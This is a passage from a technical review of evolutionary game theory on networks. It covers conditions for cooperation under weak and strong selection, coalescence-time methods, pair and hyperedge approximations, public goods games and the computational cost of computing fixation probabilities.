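For the donation game this becomes 3kb > 3k²c, or b/c > k. For very large k only the k² terms matter, and the condition becomes R + 2S > T + 2P, the one-third rule for well-mixed populations. The rule gets its name from games in which each strategy is the best reply to itself. In these games cooperators do better than defectors only above some frequency x\*, and a lone cooperator is more likely to take over the population than a neutral mutant if x\* is below 1/3.

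In a stag hunt with R = 5, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 2, x\* is 2/3 in a well-mixed population, so selection opposes a lone cooperator. With three neighbours each, the inequality becomes 80 > 68, so selection favours the cooperator. With ten neighbours, the left side is 605 and the right side is 782, so selection opposes the cooperator again.

For a lone defector the weight is p instead of 1 − p. The two weights add up to 1, so the comparison of ρC with ρD counts all frequencies equally, and cooperators need the advantage at a frequency of one half. The condition is

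(k + 1)R + (k − 1)S > (k − 1)T + (k + 1)P.

The two criteria can therefore disagree. For example, the Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 5, S = 0, T = 8 and P = 1 produces a stable mixture of half cooperators and half defectors when k = 3. In this game ρC and ρD are equal, and both exceed 1/N because each strategy does well when it is rare.

The same calculation for the other update rules gives:

| Update rule | ρC > 1/N | ρC > ρD |
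|---|---|---|
| Imitation | (k² + 4k + 3)R + (2k² + 2k − 3)S > (k² + k + 3)T + (2k² + 5k − 3)P | (k + 3)R + (k + 1)S > (k + 1)T + (k + 3)P |
| Birth-death | (k + 1)R + (2k − 1)S > (k + 1)T + (2k − 1)P | R + S > T + P |

### A single number for the network

Every condition in the right-hand column has the form σR + S > T + σP. Tarnita, Ohtsuki and colleagues (2009) proved in *Strategy selection in structured populations* that such conditions take this form under weak selection at any mutation rate, provided that payoff affects only births or only deaths and that the update rule treats the two strategies alike.

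The proof assumes small δ. Payoffs then enter only in proportion to δ, so the condition for selection to favour cooperation must have the linear form k₁R + k₂S > k₃T + k₄P for some constants. Swapping the names of the strategies gives the condition for defection, k₁P + k₂T > k₃S + k₄R. Selection cannot favour both strategies, so it must also favour cooperation exactly when k₄R + k₃S > k₂T + k₁P. The two conditions for cooperation are the same only if k₁ = k₄ and k₂ = k₃, and σ is the ratio k₁/k₂.

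A σ above 1 means that encounters between like individuals count for more than encounters between unlike ones. The donation game is enough to find its value, since

σ = [(b/c)\* + 1]/[(b/c)\* − 1].

For death-birth updating and rare mutation, this gives:

| Population | σ | N = 10 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed | (N − 2)/N | 0.8 | 0.998 |
| Star | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Regular network, k = 3 | (4N − 12)/(2N) | 1.4 | 1.994 |
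| Ring | (3N − 8)/N | 2.2 | 2.992 |

For a regular network of N individuals with k neighbours each, the general formula is σ = [(k + 1)N − 4k]/[(k − 1)N]. As N grows, σ tends to (k + 1)/(k − 1), the value from pair approximation. Mutation lowers σ. For six individuals with three neighbours each, the formula gives 1, while Tarnita and colleagues found about 0.94 in simulations with a mutation rate of 10%.

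### Why one comparison needs three lines of descent

The donation game has no three-way term, but because of a symmetry it determines how ρC compares with ρD even in games that have one. Suppose the population is equally likely to start with a lone cooperator or a lone defector. Under neutral drift, any three individuals are then as likely to be all cooperators as all defectors. With only two strategies, either all three pairs among them match or exactly one does. The probability that all three individuals are alike is therefore (S − 1)/2, where S is the sum of the three pairs' matching probabilities, so the pairwise probabilities determine the three-way ones.

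Comparing ρC with 1/N involves only the lone cooperator. Cooperators start out rare, the symmetry is gone, and the probability that three individuals all cooperate depends on when all three lines of descent meet. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations*, derived the exact condition for any two-player game on any network under death-birth updating. Let t₁, t₂ and t₃ again be the average coalescence times for walks of one, two and three steps. Let Λ be the average time until three lines have all met, starting from a node, the end of a two-step walk from it, and a random neighbour of that end. Their condition can be arranged as

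(Λ − t₁)R + (t₁ + t₂ − Λ)S > (Λ − t₃)T + (t₂ + t₃ − Λ)P.

In the donation game, Λ cancels, which leaves b(t₃ − t₁) > c t₂. Λ also cancels when we subtract the corresponding expression for a lone defector, which gives the σ rule with σ = (t₂ + t₃ − t₁)/(t₁ + t₂ − t₃). Allen and colleagues had already shown that two-way times are enough to determine this comparison for every payoff matrix.

The three-way times follow from linear equations like those for pairs. With three lines instead of two, the next move comes after 2/3 of the time, and any of the lines may make it:

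τ_ijk = 2/3 + ⅓ × [average after i moves + average after j moves + average after k moves].

Once two of three lines have merged, the remaining two take the two-way time to meet. In a large well-mixed population, two lines take about N steps to meet and three take about 4N/3. Substituting these times gives the one-third rule, R + 2S > T + 2P, which arises because a third line adds about a third to the meeting time.

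The Petersen graph, with its ten nodes and three neighbours each, has only four kinds of triplets. Solving their equations gives Λ = 12.63, alongside t₁ = 9, t₂ = 8 and t₃ = 10.33. The exact condition, and the one from pair approximation scaled to the same total, are

- exact: 3.63R + 4.37S > 2.29T + 5.71P,
- pair approximation: 4.74R + 3.26S > 2.07T + 5.93P.

In the stag hunt with payoffs 5, 0, 4 and 2, pair approximation predicts that a lone cooperator is more likely to fix than a neutral mutant, but the exact condition shows that it is less likely to (18.1 < 20.6). A lone defector is also less likely to fix than a neutral mutant. Cooperators still have the higher fixation probability (ρC > ρD), because with σ = 1.4, 1.4 × 5 + 0 = 7 exceeds 4 + 1.4 × 2 = 6.8.

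On a very large star the exact condition is again R + 2S > T + 2P, as in a well-mixed population, because the competing leaves play only with the hub, whose occupant changes so often that it cooperates about as often as a random leaf. Zhang and colleagues used their condition to study populations that switch at random between the donation game and the snowdrift game. If a fraction q of the rounds are snowdrift games, the threshold for b/c on a large star falls from infinity to (3 − q/2)/(2q), or 2.75 for q = ½. In a well-mixed population of N, cooperation becomes possible once q exceeds 3/(2N − 1), which is 1.5% for 100 individuals.

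### Groups that play one game together

Suppose that each individual plays one game with all its k neighbours at once. Let a_j be a cooperator's payoff when j of the neighbours cooperate, and b_j a defector's. Peña, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary Games of Multiplayer Cooperation on Graphs*, start from a generalised σ rule, under which cooperation has the higher fixation probability if a weighted sum of the differences a_j − b_(k−j) is positive. Each difference is what a defector with k − j cooperating neighbours would gain if everybody in the group, including the defector, switched strategy. The rule has k + 1 weights, but only their ratios matter, so k numbers replace the single σ of two-player games.

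On the ring, where groups have three members, the exact weights are 1/[2(N − 2)], 1/2 and (N − 3)/[2(N − 2)]. For k ≥ 3, the weights come from pair approximation, and for k = 3 they are 7/144, 31/144, 61/144 and 45/144.

Their main test was the volunteer's dilemma. One volunteer is enough to provide everyone in the group with a benefit b, and each volunteer pays c. Only the last weight affects b, and the threshold is its inverse:

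| Neighbours | Threshold on a large network | Large well-mixed population |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (exact) | 2 | 3 |
| 3 (pair approximation) | 3.2 | 4 |
| 6 (pair approximation) | 6.72 | 7 |
| 8 (pair approximation) | 8.82 | 9 |

Peña and colleagues checked degrees from 3 to 100 and found that, according to pair approximation, a regular network supports cooperation at least as well as a well-mixed population in every game where players benefit from others' cooperation.

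They then simulated populations of 100 and 500, with ten million runs for each estimate. The predictions matched the simulations well on the ring and on random regular networks. On lattices, and on rings where everyone has four or more neighbours, the true threshold was always higher than predicted. With six or more neighbours on these networks, it was even higher than in a well-mixed population, so pair approximation got the direction of the network's effect wrong. Loops had no effect on the threshold in the donation game on regular networks, so the error comes from the volunteer's dilemma itself, in which a contribution matters only if nobody else contributes.

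*Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* extends pair approximation to any number of strategies. Every individual organises a game with its k neighbours and also joins the k games that they organise. The k neighbours can be distributed among n strategies in (k + n − 1)!/[(n − 1)! k!] ways, which is 15 for four neighbours and three strategies. Averaging the payoffs over these distributions gives a replicator equation for the n frequencies. Under pairwise comparison, a strategy grows if its players earn more than their neighbours do. The number of averages grows only with n², or n³ under death-birth updating. The derivation makes the usual assumptions of an infinite population, equal degrees, weak selection and no triangles.

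One application is a public goods game with punishment, in which four neighbours play and contributions of c = 1 are multiplied by r = 3. Punishers contribute and also pay 0.7 per defector to fine every defector in the group. In a well-mixed population, defection is stable however large the fine is. On the network, defection becomes unstable once the fine exceeds 4.63, and contributors and punishers then coexist. However, a fine below 0.9 works less well on the network than in a well-mixed population.

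### Where triangles enter the threshold

Pair approximation fails most clearly in the public goods game. Each cooperator contributes c to every group it belongs to, the group's total is multiplied by r, and all k + 1 members share the result equally. Each individual's payoff is averaged over its k + 1 groups.

Nothing here goes beyond pairs, since a contribution is worth the same whoever else contributes. But the benefits travel further than in the donation game. Two individuals with a common neighbour meet in that neighbour's group, so help comes from as far as two steps away. An individual's return is rc times the chance that a random member of a random one of its groups cooperates. With weight 1 out of (k + 1)², that member is the individual itself; with weight 2k it is a neighbour, and with weight k² it is whoever stands at the end of a two-step walk. Under death-birth updating the rival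 is two steps away, so the condition on a symmetric network is

r[t₂ + 2k(t₃ − t₁) + k²(t₄ − t₂)] > (k + 1)² t₂.

The new quantity is t₄, and it depends on how often a three-step walk returns to its start, which can happen only around a triangle. If 𝒞 is the clustering coefficient, the chance is (k − 1)𝒞/k². Inserting it yields the exact threshold in *Imitation dynamics on networks with incomplete information* (2023):

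**r\* = (k + 1)²(N − 2)/{[(k − 1)𝒞 + k + 3]N − 2(k + 1)²}.**

Pair approximation assumes that N is infinite and 𝒞 is zero, which leaves

**r\* = (k + 1)²/(k + 3).**

For 100 individuals with six neighbours each, the thresholds are:

| Network | 𝒞 | Donation game, b/c | Public goods game, r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring, three neighbours on either side | 0.6 | 6.68 | 4.36 |
| Triangular lattice | 0.4 | 6.68 | 4.79 |
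| Symmetric network without triangles | 0 | 6.68 | 5.99 |
| Pair approximation | – | 6 | 5.44 |

The error persists in large populations. On an infinite square lattice where everyone has eight neighbours, the exact threshold is 5.79 and pair approximation gives 7.36. Pair approximation overestimates the threshold here but underestimated it in the volunteer's dilemma, so no single correction for loops would suit every game.

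Triangles affect the threshold only if benefits and competition together extend far enough across the network. Under pairwise comparison, individuals compete with their neighbours, so walks of three steps are enough to derive the exact threshold, (k + 1)(N − 1)/(N − k − 1), which does not depend on 𝒞. For large N it tends to the group size, k + 1, which is also the pair-approximation result.

### Public goods games on any network

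In *Public goods games on any population structure*, Wang and Su (2024) extended the exact condition to networks with unequal degrees. Because payoffs remain additive, their formula uses only pairwise coalescence times, even for large groups, and requires hardly more computation than the formula for the donation game.

Under death-birth updating, the threshold on a star of any size is r = 4, although a star never supports cooperation in the donation game. Again, only the leaves compete with one another. They all get the same share of the hub's group, so in that group a contributing leaf does worse than a non-contributing one by c. In its own group of two, a contributing leaf gets back rc/2 and pays c. Overall, it does better than a non-contributing leaf if rc/2 > 2c, or r > 4.

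Wang and Su also computed the thresholds for all 12,111 connected networks of three to eight nodes. Under death-birth updating, 99% had a positive threshold of at most 30, and only the fully connected networks had none. In the donation game, more than half of the networks could not support cooperation.

The comparison makes the public goods game look better than it should, because contributors get back part of their own contribution. If r exceeds the size of the group, they gain by contributing and there is no dilemma, and no group in these networks has more than eight members. On a star with ten leaves, a leaf gains from its own contributions once r exceeds 3.38, which is below the threshold of 4. The same applies to at least one of the four real networks in the study, an alliance network of 16 tribes in New Guinea, where the thresholds lie between 13 and 17 across update and payoff rules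 and the average group has about eight members. Wang and Su acknowledge the self-return but point out that it is not sufficient for selection to favor cooperation, since on a fully connected network selection opposes cooperation at any r.

Some networks do support costly cooperation. Linking the hubs of two large stars lowers the threshold to 20/11 (about 1.8), a value at which a leaf loses by contributing. Summing payoffs lowers it to 1, the lowest value at which cooperation benefits the group.

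### Closing the equations on groups

In a public goods game on an ordinary network, the groups are neighbourhoods. A hypergraph instead specifies the groups directly, as sets of individuals that may overlap. The exact ancestry method also works on hypergraphs, even when payoffs are not additive, but it then has to follow as many lines of descent as the game requires. Sheng, McAvoy and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks*, put the size of the linear system at about N^(ℓ+1) for groups of ℓ members and consider the system infeasible to solve for groups of four or more.

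Their alternative keeps the logic of pair approximation but makes the group its basic unit. Everyone belongs to k groups of size ℓ. Besides the frequency p of cooperators, the equations track the probability of each possible group composition around a cooperator and around a defector. At weak selection these probabilities settle quickly, as the pairs did. The result is easiest to picture by filling a group one member at a time. The next member cooperates with probability

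(hp + cooperators already in the group)/(h + members already in the group), where h = (ℓ − 1)k − ℓ.

For ℓ = 2 this is the familiar q_C|C = p + (1 − p)/(k − 1). For larger groups it includes an effect that pair approximation misses, which is that each further cooperator in a group makes the others more likely to cooperate. If each person belongs to two groups of three and half the population cooperates, the probability that both other members of a person's group cooperate is 0.625 if that person cooperates and 0.125 if they defect.

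Over its k − 1 other groups, a cooperator still has exactly one more cooperating companion than a defector. If a cooperator pays c per group and gives b to each companion, selection therefore favours cooperation when b/c > k, whatever the group size. A linear public goods game has the same form. A contributor gets back rc/ℓ from its own contribution, so its net cost is c(1 − r/ℓ), and each companion receives rc/ℓ. The rule then becomes r > ℓk/(k + 1), a threshold below the group size ℓ.

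The method is most useful when contributions interact. Suppose each additional contribution is worth g times the one before. For groups of three and k = 2, the threshold for the first contribution's multiplication factor is 144/(19g² + 26g + 27). This threshold is 2 if g = 1, 1.32 if g = 1.5, and 3.22 if g = 0.5.

Sheng and colleagues compared the predictions with two million simulation runs per point, at δ = 0.01 and with fewer than a hundred individuals, and found close agreement for the donation and public goods games. The approximation was also accurate on random hypergraphs and on some with unequal degrees. However, its derivation assumes that the population is large, that everyone belongs to the same number of groups of equal size, and that no loops run through several groups. Groups that overlap heavily, like the neighbourhoods on a lattice, violate this last assumption.

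The hyperedge approximation can also handle complex contagion, which ancestry methods cannot. In complex contagion, an individual's chance of adopting a strategy depends disproportionately on how many members of a group already hold it, so the strategy has no single parent to trace back to. Sheng and colleagues found that a tendency to conform to the majority lowers the fixation probability of a rare strategy and raises the threshold for cooperation, while a preference for novelty does the reverse. Both effects grow with the number of groups each individual belongs to.

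## Stronger selection and the cost of computing

Nearly all the thresholds so far hold in the limit as δ tends to zero. Real payoff differences are not infinitesimal, and at any nonzero δ the fixation probability also contains terms in δ² and higher powers, partly because selection changes which strategies are neighbours.

### How small is small?

In the diffusion formula for large regular networks, δ appears only in the product S = δN(b − kc), and the first-order result is the formula's approximation for small S. With N = 100, k = 3, b = 4 and c = 1, the first-order fixation probability at δ = 0.01 is 0.0150, and the full formula gives 0.0157. At δ = 0.1, the values are 0.060 and 0.095. If b falls to 2, the first-order value at δ = 0.1 is −0.04, which cannot be a probability. The first-order result therefore gets the size of the fixation probability right only when δ is well below 1/N.

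The threshold is less sensitive, because S changes sign at b/c = k whatever δ is. Small networks do show a shift. On a ring, the formula that Ohtsuki and Nowak use for one unbroken block of mutants holds at any selection strength. For six individuals under death-birth updating, with c = 1, it puts the thresholds for b/c at:

| δ | ρC > 1/N | ρC > ρD |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.025 | 4.03 | 4.00 |
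| 0.1 | 4.16 | 4.03 |
| 0.5 | 6.11 | 4.72 |

The two criteria for success agree only to first order in the selection strength δ. At δ = 0.1 and b/c = 4.1, a lone cooperator is more likely to fix than a lone defector, but both are less likely to fix than a neutral mutant.

On a very long ring, the threshold for b/c is 2 at every selection strength. Suppose b = 2c. If the defector at the border dies, the cooperator and the defector next to the empty node both earn 0. If the cooperator at the border dies, the cooperator and the defector next to the empty node both earn c. In each case the two competitors have equal payoffs, so they are equally likely to fill the node however strongly payoff affects reproduction.

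For networks with unequal degrees there is no such argument, so Allen and colleagues ran simulations. They used networks of 100 nodes from a small-world model and three other random models that produce some very well-connected nodes. They set c = 1 and δ = 0.025, so cooperating reduces fitness by 2.5% of its baseline, about the reduction that biologists have measured for a cooperative behaviour in yeast. With 500,000 runs per network, the sampling error is about 1.4% of 1/N, and the simulated fixation probabilities crossed 1/N very close to the calculated thresholds.

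Here δN is 2.5, so selection was no longer weak compared with chance, but the threshold was still accurate. The test does not cover larger populations, and on a network of 5,000 nodes the same δ would make δN 125. Summed payoffs also need a smaller δ because a hub can collect a large total. Allen and colleagues used 0.001 for these.

### When neither strategy disappears

Wang and colleagues simulated death-birth updating on a 100 by 100 square lattice with payoffs R = 1, S = 0, T = 1.7 and P = 0, starting from a random mixture of cooperators and defectors. At a selection strength of δ = 0.01, the patterns looked like neutral drift and the population soon reached fixation. At δ = 0.1, cooperators and defectors coexisted, and their frequencies fluctuated around a steady level.

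The replicator equation on graphs offers an explanation. For these payoffs and four neighbours, it predicts a stable mixture with about 47% cooperators, so selection favours whichever strategy has become rare. At a selection strength of 0.01, this effect was too weak to stop chance from eliminating one of the strategies.

A finite population without mutation must eventually become all C or all D, but this can take a very long time. *Evolutionary games on graphs* reports that, in a well-mixed population playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the average time to fixation grows like N ln N if at least one strategy can resist invasion by the other, and roughly like e^N if the two coexist. Going from 50 to 100 individuals multiplies the first time by 2.4 and the second by about 10²¹. If the strategies coexist, fixation in populations of this size takes too long to observe, so the average frequency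 of cooperators during coexistence is more useful than the fixation probability.

### Pair approximation under strong selection

Statistical physicists have used a different form of pair approximation to calculate this frequency. They usually model pairwise comparison, in which an individual copies a neighbour with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x/K)), where x is now the neighbour's summed payoff minus the individual's own. K measures noise, so 1/K corresponds to selection strength.

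For stronger selection, the closure is the same as before but there is no expansion in small δ. Consider a linked cooperator and defector on a square lattice. Each has three other neighbours, and the closure gives the probability of every combination of strategies among them. Each combination determines both payoffs, which go into the full copying probability. Summing over the combinations gives one equation for p_C and one for q_C|C. Neighbourhoods no longer settle before the overall frequency changes, so the two equations have to be solved together, usually by computer.

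The calculation is short when cooperators are rare. A cooperator with j cooperators among its three other neighbours earns jb − 4c, and the defector beside it earns b, so the cooperator's payoff minus the defector's is (j − 1)b − 4c. For the number of cooperators to stay constant, gains must equal losses. The number of links between cooperators must also stay constant. Each new cooperator adds one such link and each lost cooperator removes j, so under very weak selection j averages 1. The benefit then cancels and cooperation always fails, as in the weak-selection result for pairwise comparison.

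Strong selection quickly removes cooperators with few cooperating neighbours, so the survivors are better connected to one another. With K = 0.1, the average j at the balance point is 1.67, and rare cooperators can spread if c/b is below 0.217 (b/c above 4.6).

That prediction is far too optimistic. Hauert and Szabó (2025) simulated this donation game at the same noise level in *Phase transitions and symmetry breaking of cooperation on lattices*. Cooperators persisted only for c/b below 0.0211, so the benefit must be more than 47 times the cost. The four-site approximation, which follows the joint states of two-by-two blocks, is too pessimistic. It predicts that the frequency of cooperators drops suddenly from 20.6% to zero at c/b = 0.0039, whereas in the simulations it declined continuously to zero.

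Approximations with larger blocks are more accurate. For the payoffs R = 1 and S = P = 0, with noise K = 0.4, *Evolutionary games on graphs* reports that cooperators disappear in simulations when T exceeds 1.073. An approximation with three-by-three blocks gives 1.066. But no block of fixed size reproduces how cooperators disappear. Near the threshold, their frequency falls as the 0.58th power of the distance to it, whereas the three-by-three approximation predicts a linear decline. The difference arises because correlations extend over ever longer distances near the threshold.

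Triangles also matter under stronger selection, although they have no effect on the weak-selection threshold of the donation game on regular networks. As noise goes to zero on the square lattice, pair approximation predicts that cooperators survive up to T = 2, but in simulations they disappear for any T above 1. Cooperators do survive in this limit on lattices where overlapping triangles connect the whole network. Each of three cooperators in a triangle earns 2 from the other two, which is more than a neighbouring defector earns from a single cooperator, so the defector tends to copy them. If a second defector then switches, another triangle of cooperators can form.

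Strong selection can also reverse a weak-selection result. Hauert and Szabó let individuals play with their four nearest neighbours but compete with their four diagonal ones. These two networks share no links, so cooperation fails under weak selection. With K = 0.5, however, cooperators persisted up to c/b = 0.0406. Below c/b = 0.0074, the lattice formed a chessboard pattern, with more cooperators on one colour than the other. The four-site approximation reproduced this sequence, but at c/b values two to three times too high. In *Spontaneous symmetry breaking of cooperation between species* (2024), they had studied a related game in which individuals help members of another species and compete with their own.

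### Why there is no general formula

Ibsen-Jensen, Chatterjee and Nowak (2016) proved in *The computational complexity of ecological and evolutionary spatial dynamics* that no efficient algorithm can compute the fixation probability on every network at every selection strength unless P = NP. An efficient algorithm is one whose running time grows no faster than some power of the size of the problem. P = NP would mean that every problem whose solutions can be checked efficiently can also be solved efficiently, which most computer scientists doubt.

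Their model uses birth-death updating and allows one-way links. Fitness equals payoff, or zero if the payoff is negative. They studied how hard it is to decide whether the fixation probability is above zero, and to approximate it to a given accuracy. Deciding is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and approximating is at least as hard as counting the solutions of such problems. If individuals play on one network and reproduce on another, both tasks are as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the input size, regardless of time.

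The proof for the first task turns a logical formula into a network. The payoffs make a mutant stop reproducing once mutants hold half of the nodes it could replace. Each clause of the formula, such as "x or y or not z", becomes a node that must pass the mutation on to the next clause, so it can pass it to at most two of the three nodes that stand for x, y and "not z". Mutants can reach the third only through a later node that stands for the truth value of a variable. They can therefore fill the network only if some choice of truth values makes the whole formula true.

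If fitness is an exponential function of payoff, everyone can reproduce. Deciding whether fixation is possible then becomes easy, because it is possible whenever the network is connected. Approximating the fixation probability can still be just as hard.

The weak-selection threshold is easier to compute because it depends only on the slope of the fixation probability at δ = 0. In the donation game, that slope depends only on how pairs of individuals resemble each other under neutral drift. Strategy does not affect reproduction in the neutral process, so strategies on a network cannot encode a logical formula. Ibsen-Jensen and colleagues also show that linear equations give the rate at which neutral mutations accumulate on any network. The slope can be easy to compute without contradicting their theorem, because it does not determine the fixation probability at a particular larger δ.

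The theorem is about the worst case, and some simple networks can be solved exactly at any δ. On the ring and in the well-mixed population, it is enough to track the number of cooperators. On the star, it is enough to track the hub's strategy and the number of cooperating leaves, which gives 2N states instead of 2^N. Under death-birth updating, whether selection favors cooperation on the star does not depend on δ, because competing leaves differ in payoff only by the cost c.

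### What each method costs

The exact weak-selection method solves a system of linear equations for the coalescence times of all N(N − 1)/2 pairs of nodes. A network of 1,000 nodes gives 499,500 unknowns. Storing the full matrix would take about two terabytes, and doubling N multiplies the work of ordinary elimination by 64. But most entries are zero. If every node has four neighbours, each equation contains at most nine unknowns.

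Allen and colleagues used an approximate solver that exploits this. On a 2011 laptop, it took 12 seconds for 1,000 nodes with an average of four neighbours, and two minutes for 2,000. Wang and colleagues put the limit of a personal laptop lower, at around 1,000 nodes, because they consider its memory insufficient for more. The solver may explain the difference, since a laptop can store the non-zero entries but has far too little memory for the full matrix.

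The Framingham network, with just over 5,000 people, is still the largest case that Wang and colleagues know of. It took about 3.5 hours on a computing cluster. The Facebook network took 25 minutes, while the physicists' network took 23 hours, even though it is about as large and has far fewer links, probably because its equations are numerically ill-conditioned.

For a large regular network under weak selection, pair approximation gives the condition b/c > k directly, so no further computation is needed. Simulations can handle much larger populations than the coalescence equations, and they work at any selection strength. Wang and colleagues describe a 400 by 400 lattice, or 160,000 individuals, as easy for a personal laptop.

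This advantage applies to the frequency of cooperators during coexistence. Fixation probabilities near 1/N take much more computation to estimate, because a neutral mutant takes over only once in N runs on average. Measuring its fixation probability to within 1% takes about 10,000 × N runs. That is a million runs for 100 individuals, as in the 2006 simulations, but 1.6 billion for the large lattice. Each run lasts at least N time steps on average, so a single combination of b and c takes more than 10¹⁴ steps on the large lattice.
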